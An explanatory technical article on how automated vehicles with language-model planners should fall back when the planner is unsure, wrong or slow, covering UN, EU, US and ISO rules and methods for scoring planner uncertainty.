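# Choosing a fallback maneuver when a vehicle's language-model planner is unsure, wrong or unreachable

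## Automated driving, language models and the need for a fallback

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, without a human driving or supervising. Robotaxis with an empty driver's seat use one. Over the past few years, developers have begun to connect language models, mostly ones that take in images as well as text, to the planner, the part of the system that decides what the vehicle does next. These models can help with scenes that ordinary driving software handles badly, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but they can also be unsure, too slow, or wrong while sounding sure. A vehicle that relies on one therefore needs a fallback maneuver, a motion that engineers have approved in advance for when the normal plan can no longer be trusted. Examples include driving on slowly and braking to a halt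 in the lane.

### The driving task and its fallback

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering society SAE International. The international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is technically equivalent and sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Its central concept is the "dynamic driving task" (DDT), which ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, braking, watching the road and choosing when to change lanes, but not deciding where to travel. The standard, as quoted by ACT Research, describes an automated driving system (ADS) as "collectively capable of performing the entire DDT on a sustained basis". The word "sustained" excludes automatic emergency braking, which intervenes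 only briefly. At Levels 1 and 2 a human still supervises. From Level 3 up the ADS does the whole task while engaged, though below Level 5 it does so only inside its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it.

Suppose such a car is doing 120 km/h on a motorway when its forward camera fails. Radar and lidar still measure distances, but the car can no longer read signs or detect brake lights, so it cannot continue the trip as planned. The ADS moves the car to the hard shoulder, slows gently, stops and switches on the hazard lights. That motion is a minimal risk maneuver (MRM). The resulting state, with the car stopped on the shoulder and its hazard lights flashing, is the minimal risk condition (MRC).

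BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives almost the same case, along with that of a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, for which an immediate halt might be right. The maneuver depends on where the vehicle is as well as on what broke. In January 2020, BSI defined the condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Since June 2020, BSI has defined it as a stable, stopped condition that serves to reduce the risk. "Reduce" is more accurate, because a car stopped on a hard shoulder is at less risk than one travelling at 120 km/h with impaired sensing, but is still not safe.

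SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition, called driving and fallback distinct functions and noted that a Level 3 system may be able to drive without always being able to perform the fallback. At Level 3 a human must therefore be ready to take over and decide whether and how to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. A Level 4 system must reach that condition by itself, since it may have nobody to hand over to, as in an empty robotaxi.

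FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, repeats an ISO definition in which a fallback begins when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD) or the automation suffers a failure that affects driving. A dead camera clearly fits this definition. A language model that misreads a clear picture on a dry motorway fits less well, because no part has broken and the system was built for that kind of road. The engineering terms predate this kind of fault, and regulators attach legal duties to them.

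### Where the language model sits

Developers want language models in cars to help with the "long tail" of situations that are each too rare for anyone to collect enough examples. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so software that checks only for free space would drive past. A model with general knowledge of the world can identify the danger of being near a burning car and prompt the robotaxi to turn around or take another street.

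Vision-language models (VLMs) and vision-language-action models (VLAs) can both do this work. Both take images and text as input, but a VLM outputs text and a VLA outputs motion. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues) traces a line of research from VLMs to VLAs, driven by the complaint that a VLM can explain a scene without choosing an action. The model can go in three places in a vehicle.

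**A VLA on board outputs the trajectory.** In NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, for example, a language-model backbone takes in camera video, the car's recent motion and an optional text instruction, and generates a short causal explanation. A second network then turns the backbone's internal state into 64 waypoints covering the next 6.4 seconds. The published Alpamayo models run in the cloud, not in customers' cars, and NVIDIA (2026) describes them as "teachers" from which developers train smaller "student" models, a process called distillation. The students have to be smaller because the largest Alpamayo model needed more than 70 GB of memory in NVIDIA's test, and the in-car computer meant for the students has 64 GB. NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled versions around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

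Chinese carmakers brought vision-language-action (VLA) models to customers sooner. Li Auto has delivered two electric models with its "VLA Driver" as standard since August and September 2025. *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) reports that a second version later began going out to nearly a million users. XPENG planned to start sending its VLA 2.0 to customers in March 2026. XPENG (2026) states that VLA 2.0 "remains a supervised intelligent driving system", so the driver is the fallback. The large number of users is therefore not evidence of driverless operation. In March, XPENG was also testing a robotaxi with the same software on public roads, and it intended to begin trial operations later in the year.

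XPENG removed the step in which its model turns what it sees into language before acting, so a product sold as a "VLA" may not produce a sentence that anyone could check. Not every network that goes straight from sensors to steering contains a language model, either. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of such "end-to-end" systems, and quotes a Waymo executive who says that pure versions failed to meet his company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo sells the alternative, so this is a competitor's judgment, though one based on a great deal of driving. Many other VLAs exist only in research, and most of the models that Jiang and colleagues compare learned from public driving datasets or simulators.

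**A slower VLM on board advises another planner.** Waymo's robotaxis are the main example on the road. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a VLM trained using Google's Gemini interprets the scene. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the VLM's contributions "hints" and describes such models as too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space. The planner is "conventional" only in that it does not wait for the VLM's text output, since Waymo also uses large learned models to generate its trajectories.

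Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, has designed a stricter separation. Its slow layer passes structured guidance to the planner and outputs no trajectories. This guidance can, for example, make the car more cautious, stop it from overtaking or make it yield more readily (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*). Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) presents the design as a way of keeping generative models out of the safety loop. It describes the architecture but does not show how many vehicles carry it or how well it works.

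**A model answers over a network.** The car sends a description or images to a much larger model in a data center and uses the reply. On Mobileye's *MBLY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, chief executive Amnon Shashua proposed an in-car VLM that calls on far bigger ones in the cloud when a situation develops. He suggested that the cloud models could take over many tasks of the people who now assist vehicles remotely. These models would interpret the situation, but according to Schwiger, Shashua stressed that driving decisions would stay in the car. In January 2026 this third position was still a plan, well behind the other two in use on the road.

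### Confidence, abstention and hallucination

A planner needs a usable measure of its own doubt before it can fall back when unsure. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In an invented example, a planner has to pick the open lane at 1,000 sets of roadworks. At 800 of them it gives a confidence of 95% and picks correctly 760 times. At the other 200 it gives 60% and picks correctly 120 times. The planner is perfectly calibrated, because both confidence figures match its record, but it still picks the wrong lane at 120 of the 1,000 sites.

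Abstention means that a model declines to answer or act because it may be wrong. If engineers make this planner abstain whenever its confidence is below 80%, it withholds the 200 doubtful picks. This prevents 80 mistakes but also discards 120 correct picks. The error rate among the picks it acts on falls from 12% to 5%. The planner still makes the other 40 mistakes, each with 95% confidence.

Good calibration is not enough for this to work. A planner that gave 88% at every site would also be perfectly calibrated, since 880 of its 1,000 picks are correct, but no threshold could separate its good picks from its bad ones. Poor calibration is worse. If the picks at 95% had been right only 80% of the time, 160 mistakes would have passed the same threshold, and the car could not have detected the problem from the numbers available to it. Real driving models rarely provide a single confidence percentage,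 so researchers have to construct an uncertainty score from other signals.

A hallucination is output that states as fact something the model's input or the world does not support. At the roadworks, the model might report a worker waving the car through when there is only a sign on a post. Jiang and colleagues warn that VLMs in driving systems may hallucinate hazards, and Mobileye lists hallucination among the problems that remain even with very powerful models. A model that sees every cone correctly but misjudges the width of the gap has made an error but not hallucinated, because it hasn't invented anything.

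### Unsure, wrong or late

The 80 mistakes that the threshold stopped and the 40 that it let through pose different engineering problems. When the model is unsure and its score shows it, the car has a warning before it acts. Engineers must make that score reliable and decide how high it can go before the car stops driving normally.

The confidence score gives no warning when the model is wrong but confident. Lowering the threshold for abstention helps little, because hundreds of good choices have the same score as the bad ones. Detecting these errors requires a check that doesn't rely on the model's own confidence. Waymo, for example, runs a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Such a check can reject a path that crosses a wall, but it is less likely to reject one that is legal and clear of obstacles yet based on a misreading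 of what a police officer wants.

The third condition, a late or missing answer, is the easiest of the three to detect, because a timer can do it without judging whether any answer is correct. The car keeps moving while it waits. NVIDIA reports that an early Alpamayo model ran in urban road tests with a delay of 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 3.3 meters. If a reply takes two seconds, the car travels 67 meters at that speed, and the reply may correctly describe a place the car has already left. The conditions can also coincide, since a model that writes out long reasoning about a strange scene takes longer to finish. Jiang and colleagues note that early systems' lengthy descriptions added delay.

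How much each condition matters depends on the model's role. If a VLA outputs the trajectory, a missing answer means there is no new trajectory. If a VLM only advises, the planner continues without the advice, and Mobileye therefore argues that its slow layer does not affect safety. This is largely right about collisions, because the fast layer will avoid hitting a police officer whether or not the VLM has understood the officer's signal. The argument is less convincing about everything else. Wrong advice can make a car wait or turn around for a hazard that does not exist, and advice about a burning vehicle is useless if it arrives when the car is already beside it.

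### Why a moving car cannot simply abstain

When a chatbot declines a question, the user loses a little time and can ask someone else. Much of the appeal of abstention comes from settings like this, where declining does little harm and a wrong answer may do more.

If the planner outputs nothing, the ADS must still drive the car. At 120 km/h, the car travels 33 meters every second, and the ADS must choose between following the last trajectory, following a slower version of it and braking. The last trajectory may remain usable for a few seconds, but it does not account for anything that has appeared since it was planned. Braking to a stop at a moderate 3 meters per second squared takes 11 seconds and about 185 meters, and the ADS must keep the car in its lane and respond to traffic throughout.

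The risk continues after the car stops. Drivers behind have to notice a stationary car in a live lane and get around it. Passengers may climb out into traffic. On a narrow street the car may block an ambulance, and if it stops in front of a fire, it may be in the worst available place. Stopping on a hard shoulder reduces some of these dangers, if there is one and the car can still detect its surroundings well enough to reach it.

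In the roadworks example, if the car came to a full stop every time the planner abstained, it would stop 200 times to prevent 80 mistakes, and the other 120 stops would interrupt a correct plan. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the mistakes would have led to and where the car would have stopped. A wrong lane choice at walking pace may mean a few seconds of reversing, while a needless stop just past a bend on a fast road could kill someone. At many of the 200 sites, it would be better to slow down, keep a larger gap and look again, so a fallback maneuver need not end in a minimal risk condition.

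## What the rules require when normal driving cannot continue

A designer can have the car slow down and look again instead of stopping only where the law allows it. Vehicle rules require an automated vehicle to stop after certain events, such as a serious fault or a collision. The main rules do not list a planner's uncertainty about the scene among those events. The designer's choice of maneuvers therefore depends partly on whether that uncertainty falls under one of the listed events.

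### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes vehicle rules, voted for two parallel texts on automated driving. It needed two because countries certify vehicles in different ways. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which an authority approves each type of vehicle and other member countries recognize that approval.

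Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and it would enter into force on the day of adoption, at the end of January 2027. A country may accept the regulation but give notice that it will not apply it from that date. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News) puts entry into force about a month after the June vote, which cannot be right for Regulation 185.

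The global regulation has a weaker legal effect, because it doesn't bind carmakers in a country until that country brings it into its own rules. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country in the 1998 agreement should start a process to adopt some or all of the text. A country that decides it cannot do so gives its reasons in writing.

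Both texts divide driving into nominal, critical and failure situations. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by a company that sells testing software, describes a failure situation as one in which a system fault, such as a broken sensor or computer, compromises the ability to drive at all. A fallback must end in a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's new name for a minimal risk condition (MRC). A British working paper of September 2026 discusses the reasons for entering one: collisions, faults, remote termination, ODD exits and a human user's failure to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarizes UN papers, the paper also identifies open questions about how to define the condition and what duties follow it.

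The last reason on the list is still under discussion. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group want an explicit rule that the ADS must fall back if the user is not suitably engaged when the time for a handover runs out. An amendment of June 2026, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, has makers describe how a feature responds to a failure, whether by fallback, redundancy, diversity of systems or removal of some automated functions.

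The UN's deceleration figure of 4 m/s² applies to the fallback to a mitigated risk condition. It appears in a table in an annex on test scenarios. The figure was provisional, and shown in brackets, until the drafters confirmed it in May 2026. The same amendment replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in the table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. Because the figure applies to the fallback, it should not limit how hard a car brakes for a child who runs into the road. At 4 m/s², a car needs about 8 seconds and 139 meters to stop from 120 km/h, and 3.5 seconds and 24 meters from 50 km/h.

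### What counts as an acceptable end state

The UN rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. Under proposed guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on and possibly the hazard lights. Its examples are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. The drafters intend the guidance to explain the rules without adding obligations, and their working party submitted a version to the Forum's November 2026 session.

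That range runs from a car blocking the fast lane to one parked in a side street. SAE International has tried to narrow it for ODD exits. Its proposed wording, reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would require the ADS to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not the feature relies on a human to take over. In a paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE also pointed out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stop location.

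A designer deciding whether an in-lane stop is good enough must therefore argue from general principles. One is that the ADS should drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US car industry trade association, objects that this phrase comes with no objective way to measure it. The objection is reasonable, particularly in the US, where the law requires vehicle standards to be measurable.

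An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society offers a more precise test, which distinguishes the state an ADS can attain from the state people should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so people can expect only a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys important sensors, the ADS may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, even though the vehicle and the road would have allowed a better stop. On this view the ADS has failed, even if it responded to the loss of its sensors as well as it could.

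The distinction is a proposal, not part of SAE's standard, but it closes a loophole. If an ADS only had to reach whatever end state it could manage, a maker could lower the requirement by building a worse system. A planner too unsure to cross one lane to an open shoulder is in the same position as the car that hit the deer.

### The EU regulation and UN Regulation 157

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is already in force and is more specific. It covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between hubs or park themselves. The ADS must perform a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) when it reaches the boundary of its ODD, or when a failure in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle prevents it from performing the driving task. It must also aim to perform an MRM after an accident. Passengers must be able to request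 one. If a fault does not significantly compromise the ADS's performance, the ADS must respond safely but need not stop.

During the maneuver, the ADS should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s², although a severe failure can justify more. It must stop the vehicle in the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. This requirement is stricter than the UN's list of examples because an in-lane stop is hard to justify if the car could safely have reached the shoulder. The vehicle may leave the MRC only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone.

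The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking. It adds technical requirements for parking systems so that makers can eventually sell them without the EU's limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. Under the amendment, recognized misuse or damage must lead directly to an MRC. But a car that only appears to leave its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside.

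Of the provisions discussed here, this one comes closest to dealing with an uncertain system. It allows brief uncertainty without requiring a formal stop. But it applies only to parking, at no more than 30 km/h, so it is a poor guide to how long a planner may remain unsure on a motorway.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems at Level 3. When the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take control. If the driver doesn't respond, the system starts an MRM no sooner than ten seconds after the request, unless a severe failure requires an immediate one. It again aims to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². The regulation's examples of unplanned events that require a handover are all outside the car, and include roadworks, bad weather and an approaching emergency vehicle. A car at 120 km/h travels 333 meters in ten seconds, so a handover is too slow to resolve uncertainty about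 something 100 meters ahead.

### The United States

No US federal safety standard specifies when an ADS must fall back or where it must stop. NHTSA proposed a voluntary program, AV STEP, with two levels of participation. In NHTSA (2024), the level depends on whether a vehicle's operations need fallback personnel. NHTSA (2025) includes the system's fallback response among the protocols for an application. A maker that did not apply would have no duties under the program.

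More recent federal work has not filled that gap. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (March 2026) concerns an older standard on gear selection. In July 2026 the agency began to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on remote assistance, roadworks and behavior after a crash. GlobalAutoRegs gives 31 July 2027 as the end of the comment period, which NHTSA may extend. The agency can still order a recall over a safety defect, so a dangerous fallback has legal consequences even without a standard for it.

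The global regulation could eventually fill the gap, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation expects problems with several clauses. One would require a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. In parts of the United States, an agent may take a long time to arrive, and the car may be stopped in traffic.

California, which regulates driverless vehicles through testing and deployment permits, defines a minimal risk condition in its 2018 rules as a low-risk operating condition that the vehicle automatically resorts to when the automated driving system (ADS) fails or when a human driver does not respond to a request to take over. The definition does not mention a planner that still works but has a low confidence score. China's new mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, is more demanding about the maneuver itself.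 If the human in a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the ADS must be able to change lanes as part of its minimal risk maneuver.

### Three ISO standards for three sources of danger

Carmakers also follow engineering standards, which help them show that a vehicle is safe enough to approve or sell. Three of these standards matter for a language-model planner, and each addresses a different source of danger.

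ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory fault that corrupts a planner's weights and makes the car swerve. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it and how easily someone could control it. Higher ratings require stricter development. An empty robotaxi has no one on board to correct the swerve, which raises the hazard's rating.

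ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, whether from an incomplete specification, a limit in what the system can do, or foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for the conditions that expose these weaknesses, then improve the system or restrict its use. If a vision-language model hallucinates a worker waving the car through while its hardware and software are running as designed, the hazard falls under this standard.

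ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both approaches to AI components in road vehicles. It covers the data, training, testing and monitoring of a model. For example, if the training images contained too few temporary signs, engineers would find guidance there on detecting and correcting the shortage. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs.

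The EU regulation makes the same distinction between broken and insufficient systems. It uses "functional safety" for hazards from malfunctioning behavior and "operational safety" for hazards "without system faults", which come from insufficiencies such as a false or missed detection.

### Is low confidence a failure, an ODD exit or neither?

Suppose a driverless car with all its sensors working approaches a junction in daylight on a dry, well-mapped street. A police officer makes a gesture, and the planner assigns a 55% probability to "go" and 45% to "wait".

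The car's low confidence score is not a failure under the EU regulation, which defines a failure as the end of an intended behavior because of a fault, and a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software. The car's engineers wanted low confidence in an ambiguous scene, so the score is intended behavior and nothing abnormal has happened. The UN's category of failure situations, as Foretellix describes it, also starts from a system fault.

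If a planner cannot interpret a police officer's gesture, the case for calling that a failure has to rest on broader provisions. The EU definition of "malfunctioning behaviour" includes unintended behavior that involves no failure, and the automated driving system (ADS) must evaluate its ability to perform the whole driving task. The regulation also lists police officers among the things an ADS may have to respond to. If the maker designed the car for streets where officers direct traffic, a car whose planner cannot interpret them cannot perform part of its driving task. The Stanford essay's reasoning supports this, since nothing is wrong with the vehicle or the road and a competent driver would have understood the gesture.

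This is a good argument about who is responsible for the shortfall, but it does not show that the car must stop permanently. The duty to perform an MRM begins when a failure prevents the ADS from driving, and waiting at the junction for a clearer gesture still counts as driving. The argument becomes much stronger if the doubt persists and the ADS has no safe way to continue.

The EU regulation requires an automated driving system (ADS) to recognize conditions including rain, light, fog, lane markings, type of road and location. All of these are outside the vehicle, and the maker sets the limits. If the maker excluded junctions where officers direct traffic, a car at such a junction has left its operational design domain (ODD), and the planner's low confidence score may be the first sign of it. The same would be true in fog thicker than the maker's limit. But the score is only evidence, because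 a car whose planner was 99% confident in the same fog would be just as far outside its ODD.

If a maker defined the ODD as every situation in which the planner's confidence exceeds 80%, the definition would be circular, though the EU's open-ended definition of an ODD may not rule this out. The car would be inside its ODD whenever the planner's confidence was above 80%, even if the planner was wrong. An inspector could not tell from the road and the weather whether the car was allowed to drive there. The Stanford essay identifies a similar problem with minimal risk conditions: if the term means any state that an ADS can reach, every ADS reaches one by definition.

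The officer's gesture involves neither a fault nor an ODD exit. The planner has met a limit of its ability inside its ODD, which fits best under "operational safety" in the EU regulation and under ISO 21448. No specific rule then demands an immediate MRM, but the ADS still has general duties to adapt its behavior to safety risks, interact safely with police officers and avoid unreasonable risk. Slowing down is a legitimate response if it is safe in the circumstances, because the regulation's definition of a "control strategy" includes temporary limits on performance, such as a lower maximum speed, as well as MRMs and remote intervention.

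This third reading is the most convincing when a low score is the only sign of trouble, but it still lets a designer choose an MRM. SAE's definition, as the Stanford essay quotes it, covers trips that "cannot or should not be continued", and "should not" is broad enough to include serious doubt. BSI lists breakdowns, ADS failures, ODD exits and unresponsive drivers only as examples of reasons to stop.

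The same reasoning gives different answers for other planner problems under the EU regulation:

| What has happened | Best classification | What the ADS must do |
|---|---|---|
| The planner crashes and outputs no trajectory | Failure | Perform an MRM if it cannot drive without the planner |
| A cloud model does not reply, but the onboard planner is designed to drive without it | Neither | Continue to drive safely |
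| Confidence is low in fog beyond the maker's limit | ODD exit | Perform an MRM, whatever the score |
| Confidence is low about an officer's gesture inside the ODD | Neither at first | Respond safely, for example by waiting; perform an MRM if it can no longer drive |
| Confidence is high in a wrong reading of the gesture | Neither | Respond correctly to the officer, though the score gives no warning |

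### No common confidence threshold

The EU regulation sets no confidence score at which a vehicle must fall back, and the published summaries of the UN rules do not indicate one. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on manufacturers' safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, likewise contrasts the global regulation's approach with a single performance metric. ISO 23793-1, the standard that classifies minimal risk maneuvers, does not cover the detection methods that trigger them, according to a summary of ISO (2024).

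There are good reasons not to set a legal minimum for a planner's confidence score. An inspector can measure a deceleration of 4 m/s² the same way in any car, but 80% confidence from one planner may correspond to a very different error rate from 80% in another. A minimum would not help with a planner that gives the same score everywhere, and it would give makers a reason to adjust their scores upward.

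Leaving the choice to makers means that two cars with equally uncertain planners may behave differently, one driving on and the other stopping. An authority has no common figure by which to judge them, so it must assess each maker's evidence. The British government has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provisions for assessment, which makes the authority's task harder.

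The UN plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by the January 2029 session of its working party. Japan has proposed reviewing whether systems that use one AI model for the whole driving task need separate requirements. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through makers' internal processes, without AI tests for each product. If the Dutch approach is adopted, a common threshold is unlikely, and each maker will continue to choose its own threshold and justify it to the authorities.

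## Measuring how unsure a planner is

A maker that sets its own confidence threshold needs an uncertainty score to compare with it. The car computes this score while driving, and the score should be higher when the planner is more likely to be wrong. Researchers often grade such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 100% for a perfect uncertainty score and 50% for a random one.

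A planner can be unsure for two reasons. The scene may be ambiguous, as when a police officer makes a half-finished gesture. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training would not resolve it. The scene may also be unlike anything in the training data, which is epistemic uncertainty and would shrink with more data. Some uncertainty scores respond mainly to one kind, so a low score does not rule out the other.

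### The probability of the plan

A language model writes a plan one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and gives each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole plan. Bhatt, Siva and colleagues (2025), in *UNCAP*, use its negative logarithm as their uncertainty score:

$$u(o,\pi) = -\log p(\pi \mid o)$$

Here *o* is the model's input, including the camera image and the prompt, and *π* is the plan, such as "wait, then proceed after the vehicle on the right". A plan with probability 0.78 scores 0.25, and one with probability 0.43 scores 0.84.

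The score adds almost no delay, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But engineers need access to those probabilities, and the interface to OpenAI's GPT-5 did not provide them, so Bhatt and colleagues could not report confidence gains for that model. Producing the plan itself took 1.33 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 18 meters.

UNCAP is a system in which simulated cars send each other short text messages about what they can see. Without messages, the model's average confidence in its plans was 0.43, and the driving score, which combines progress, obeying the rules and comfort, was 48.9%. In an intermediate version, cars used messages from every other car without first selecting the relevant ones, and the driving score was 78.8% with an average confidence of 0.44. The full system scored 80.3% with an average confidence of 0.78. Most of the improvement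 in driving therefore came without any real rise in confidence, which suggests that confidence does not closely track good driving. These are averages over a small set of scenarios, so they cannot show whether the individual plans with low confidence were the ones that went wrong.

The score also penalizes length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a plan of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and a plan of 20 tokens has one of 0.12, though the model is no less sure of any word. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), on detecting failures in robots, sets out two alternatives for a plan of *K* tokens, the average and the maximum:

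$$u_{\text{avg}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k \qquad u_{\text{max}} = \max_k\,(-\log p_k)$$

The maximum is useful in driving because a plan of 20 words may depend on whether one of them is "left" or "right". Engineers can also replace the probability of the chosen token with the entropy at each position, −Σ *p* log *p* over all possible tokens, which also accounts for the tokens the model did not choose.

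A planner runs continuously, so engineers must also decide how to combine scores over time. The evidence on this comes from robots and is mixed. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) gives extra weight to moments when a robot's motion fluctuates, on the grounds that an even average predicts failure poorly. *AdaNav* (2025), which studies agents that navigate by following instructions, found that persistently high entropy was associated with failure, while short spikes also occurred in successful runs. At motorway speed, a vehicle travels a long way while waiting to see whether entropy stays high. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) avoids this wait by learning to predict a run's eventual success from the probabilities at each step, adjusting each estimate toward the one that follows it. With this method, even single-step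 probabilities became competitive with other scores on simulated and real robots.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence, for example from 0 to 10, and use 1 − *c*/10 as the uncertainty score, where *c* is the rating. This works even if the interface doesn't provide probabilities. It requires a few extra tokens, or a second reply if the question is sent separately.

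Hua, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoTrust*, tried a yes-or-no version on six models, four of them built for driving. After each question about a road scene, they asked whether the model was sure that it had answered accurately. They then computed two figures:

$$\text{UAcc} = \frac{\text{right and sure} + \text{wrong and unsure}}{\text{all answers}} \qquad \text{OC} = \frac{\text{wrong and sure}}{\text{all answers}}$$

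DriveLM-Challenge, a driving model, had the highest uncertainty-based accuracy (UAcc), at 71%. It flagged roughly nine in ten of its answers as uncertain, and because only 35% of its answers were right, the flag was usually correct. LLaVA-v1.6, a general model, was right 54% of the time but flagged almost none of its wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini flagged about a third of its answers, but its average figures imply that these were wrong only slightly more often than the rest, at about 46% against 43%.

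Newer models are more accurate than those, but Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found a problem that greater accuracy may not fix. They had a small VLM describe an image, reason about it, give an answer and then state its confidence. When they replaced the answer with a different one and kept everything else the same, the stated confidence barely changed in 58% to 72% of cases. Hiding part of the written reasoning lowered the confidence slightly, but hiding all of it returned the confidence to about its original level or higher. Even when the model wrote "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence usually changed by no more than 0.02.

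A version that other researchers had trained to be better calibrated was even less sensitive to a changed answer. Yang and colleagues explain that a model can achieve good calibration by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking its work on the question at hand. A planner's "8 out of 10" might then reflect how often it is right at junctions in general, without accounting for the van approaching this one. The experiments used mathematics and image puzzles, so the size of the effect in driving is unknown. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) found something similar in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, where open models gave confident driving decisions even when the image was blank.

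### Sampling the plan several times

Engineers can also generate the plan several times with some randomness and measure how much the results differ. Comparing the raw text does not work well, because "give way to the van" and "let the van pass" are different sentences with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which researchers developed for text answers, solves this by grouping the samples by meaning first:

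$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

where *p_c* is the share of samples in group *c*. Suppose a car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming van, and its planner produces these ten plans:

| Meaning | Sampled plans | Share | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | "Give way to the van", "let the van pass, then turn" and four other wordings | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Go | "Turn now", "turn before the van arrives", "proceed, the gap is long enough" | 0.3 | 0.36 |
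| Stop | "Stop at the line and stay there" | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | Ten plans | 1.0 | **0.90** |

The maximum for three groups is ln 3, or 1.10, so this planner is very unsure. Without the grouping, ten different sentences would give ln 10, or 2.30, even if all ten meant "yield".

The entropy depends on how the engineers group the samples. Over the next second, yielding and stopping both mean braking, and merging them lowers the entropy to 0.61. Entropy also doesn't measure consequences. Six samples for "go", three for "yield" and one for "stop" would give the same 0.90, though a car that follows the majority would now turn in front of the van. The share of samples that contradict the chosen plan in a dangerous way may be a more useful trigger. For the original ten samples, that share is zero if the car yields and seven in ten if it goes.

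When all ten samples are "go", the entropy is zero whether or not the gap is long enough, so sampling cannot reveal a mistake that every sample shares. Ten samples are also too few to reliably catch a less common answer. If the model would produce "yield" 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten contains it.

Delay is the main practical obstacle. At UNCAP's 1.33 seconds per plan, generating ten plans in a row would take 13 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h would cover 185 meters in that time. Generating them in parallel is faster but needs more memory and computing power, and the system must still sort the plans by meaning. If the planner can choose only "yield", "go" or "stop", engineers can instead read the three probabilities from a single pass.

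Another option is to word the same instruction in several ways and combine the model's confidence across the versions. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), this consistently reduced a robot model's calibration error. It helps when a model is sensitive to the wording of its prompt, but not when a cyclist is hidden behind a truck, because every version of the prompt comes with the same picture.

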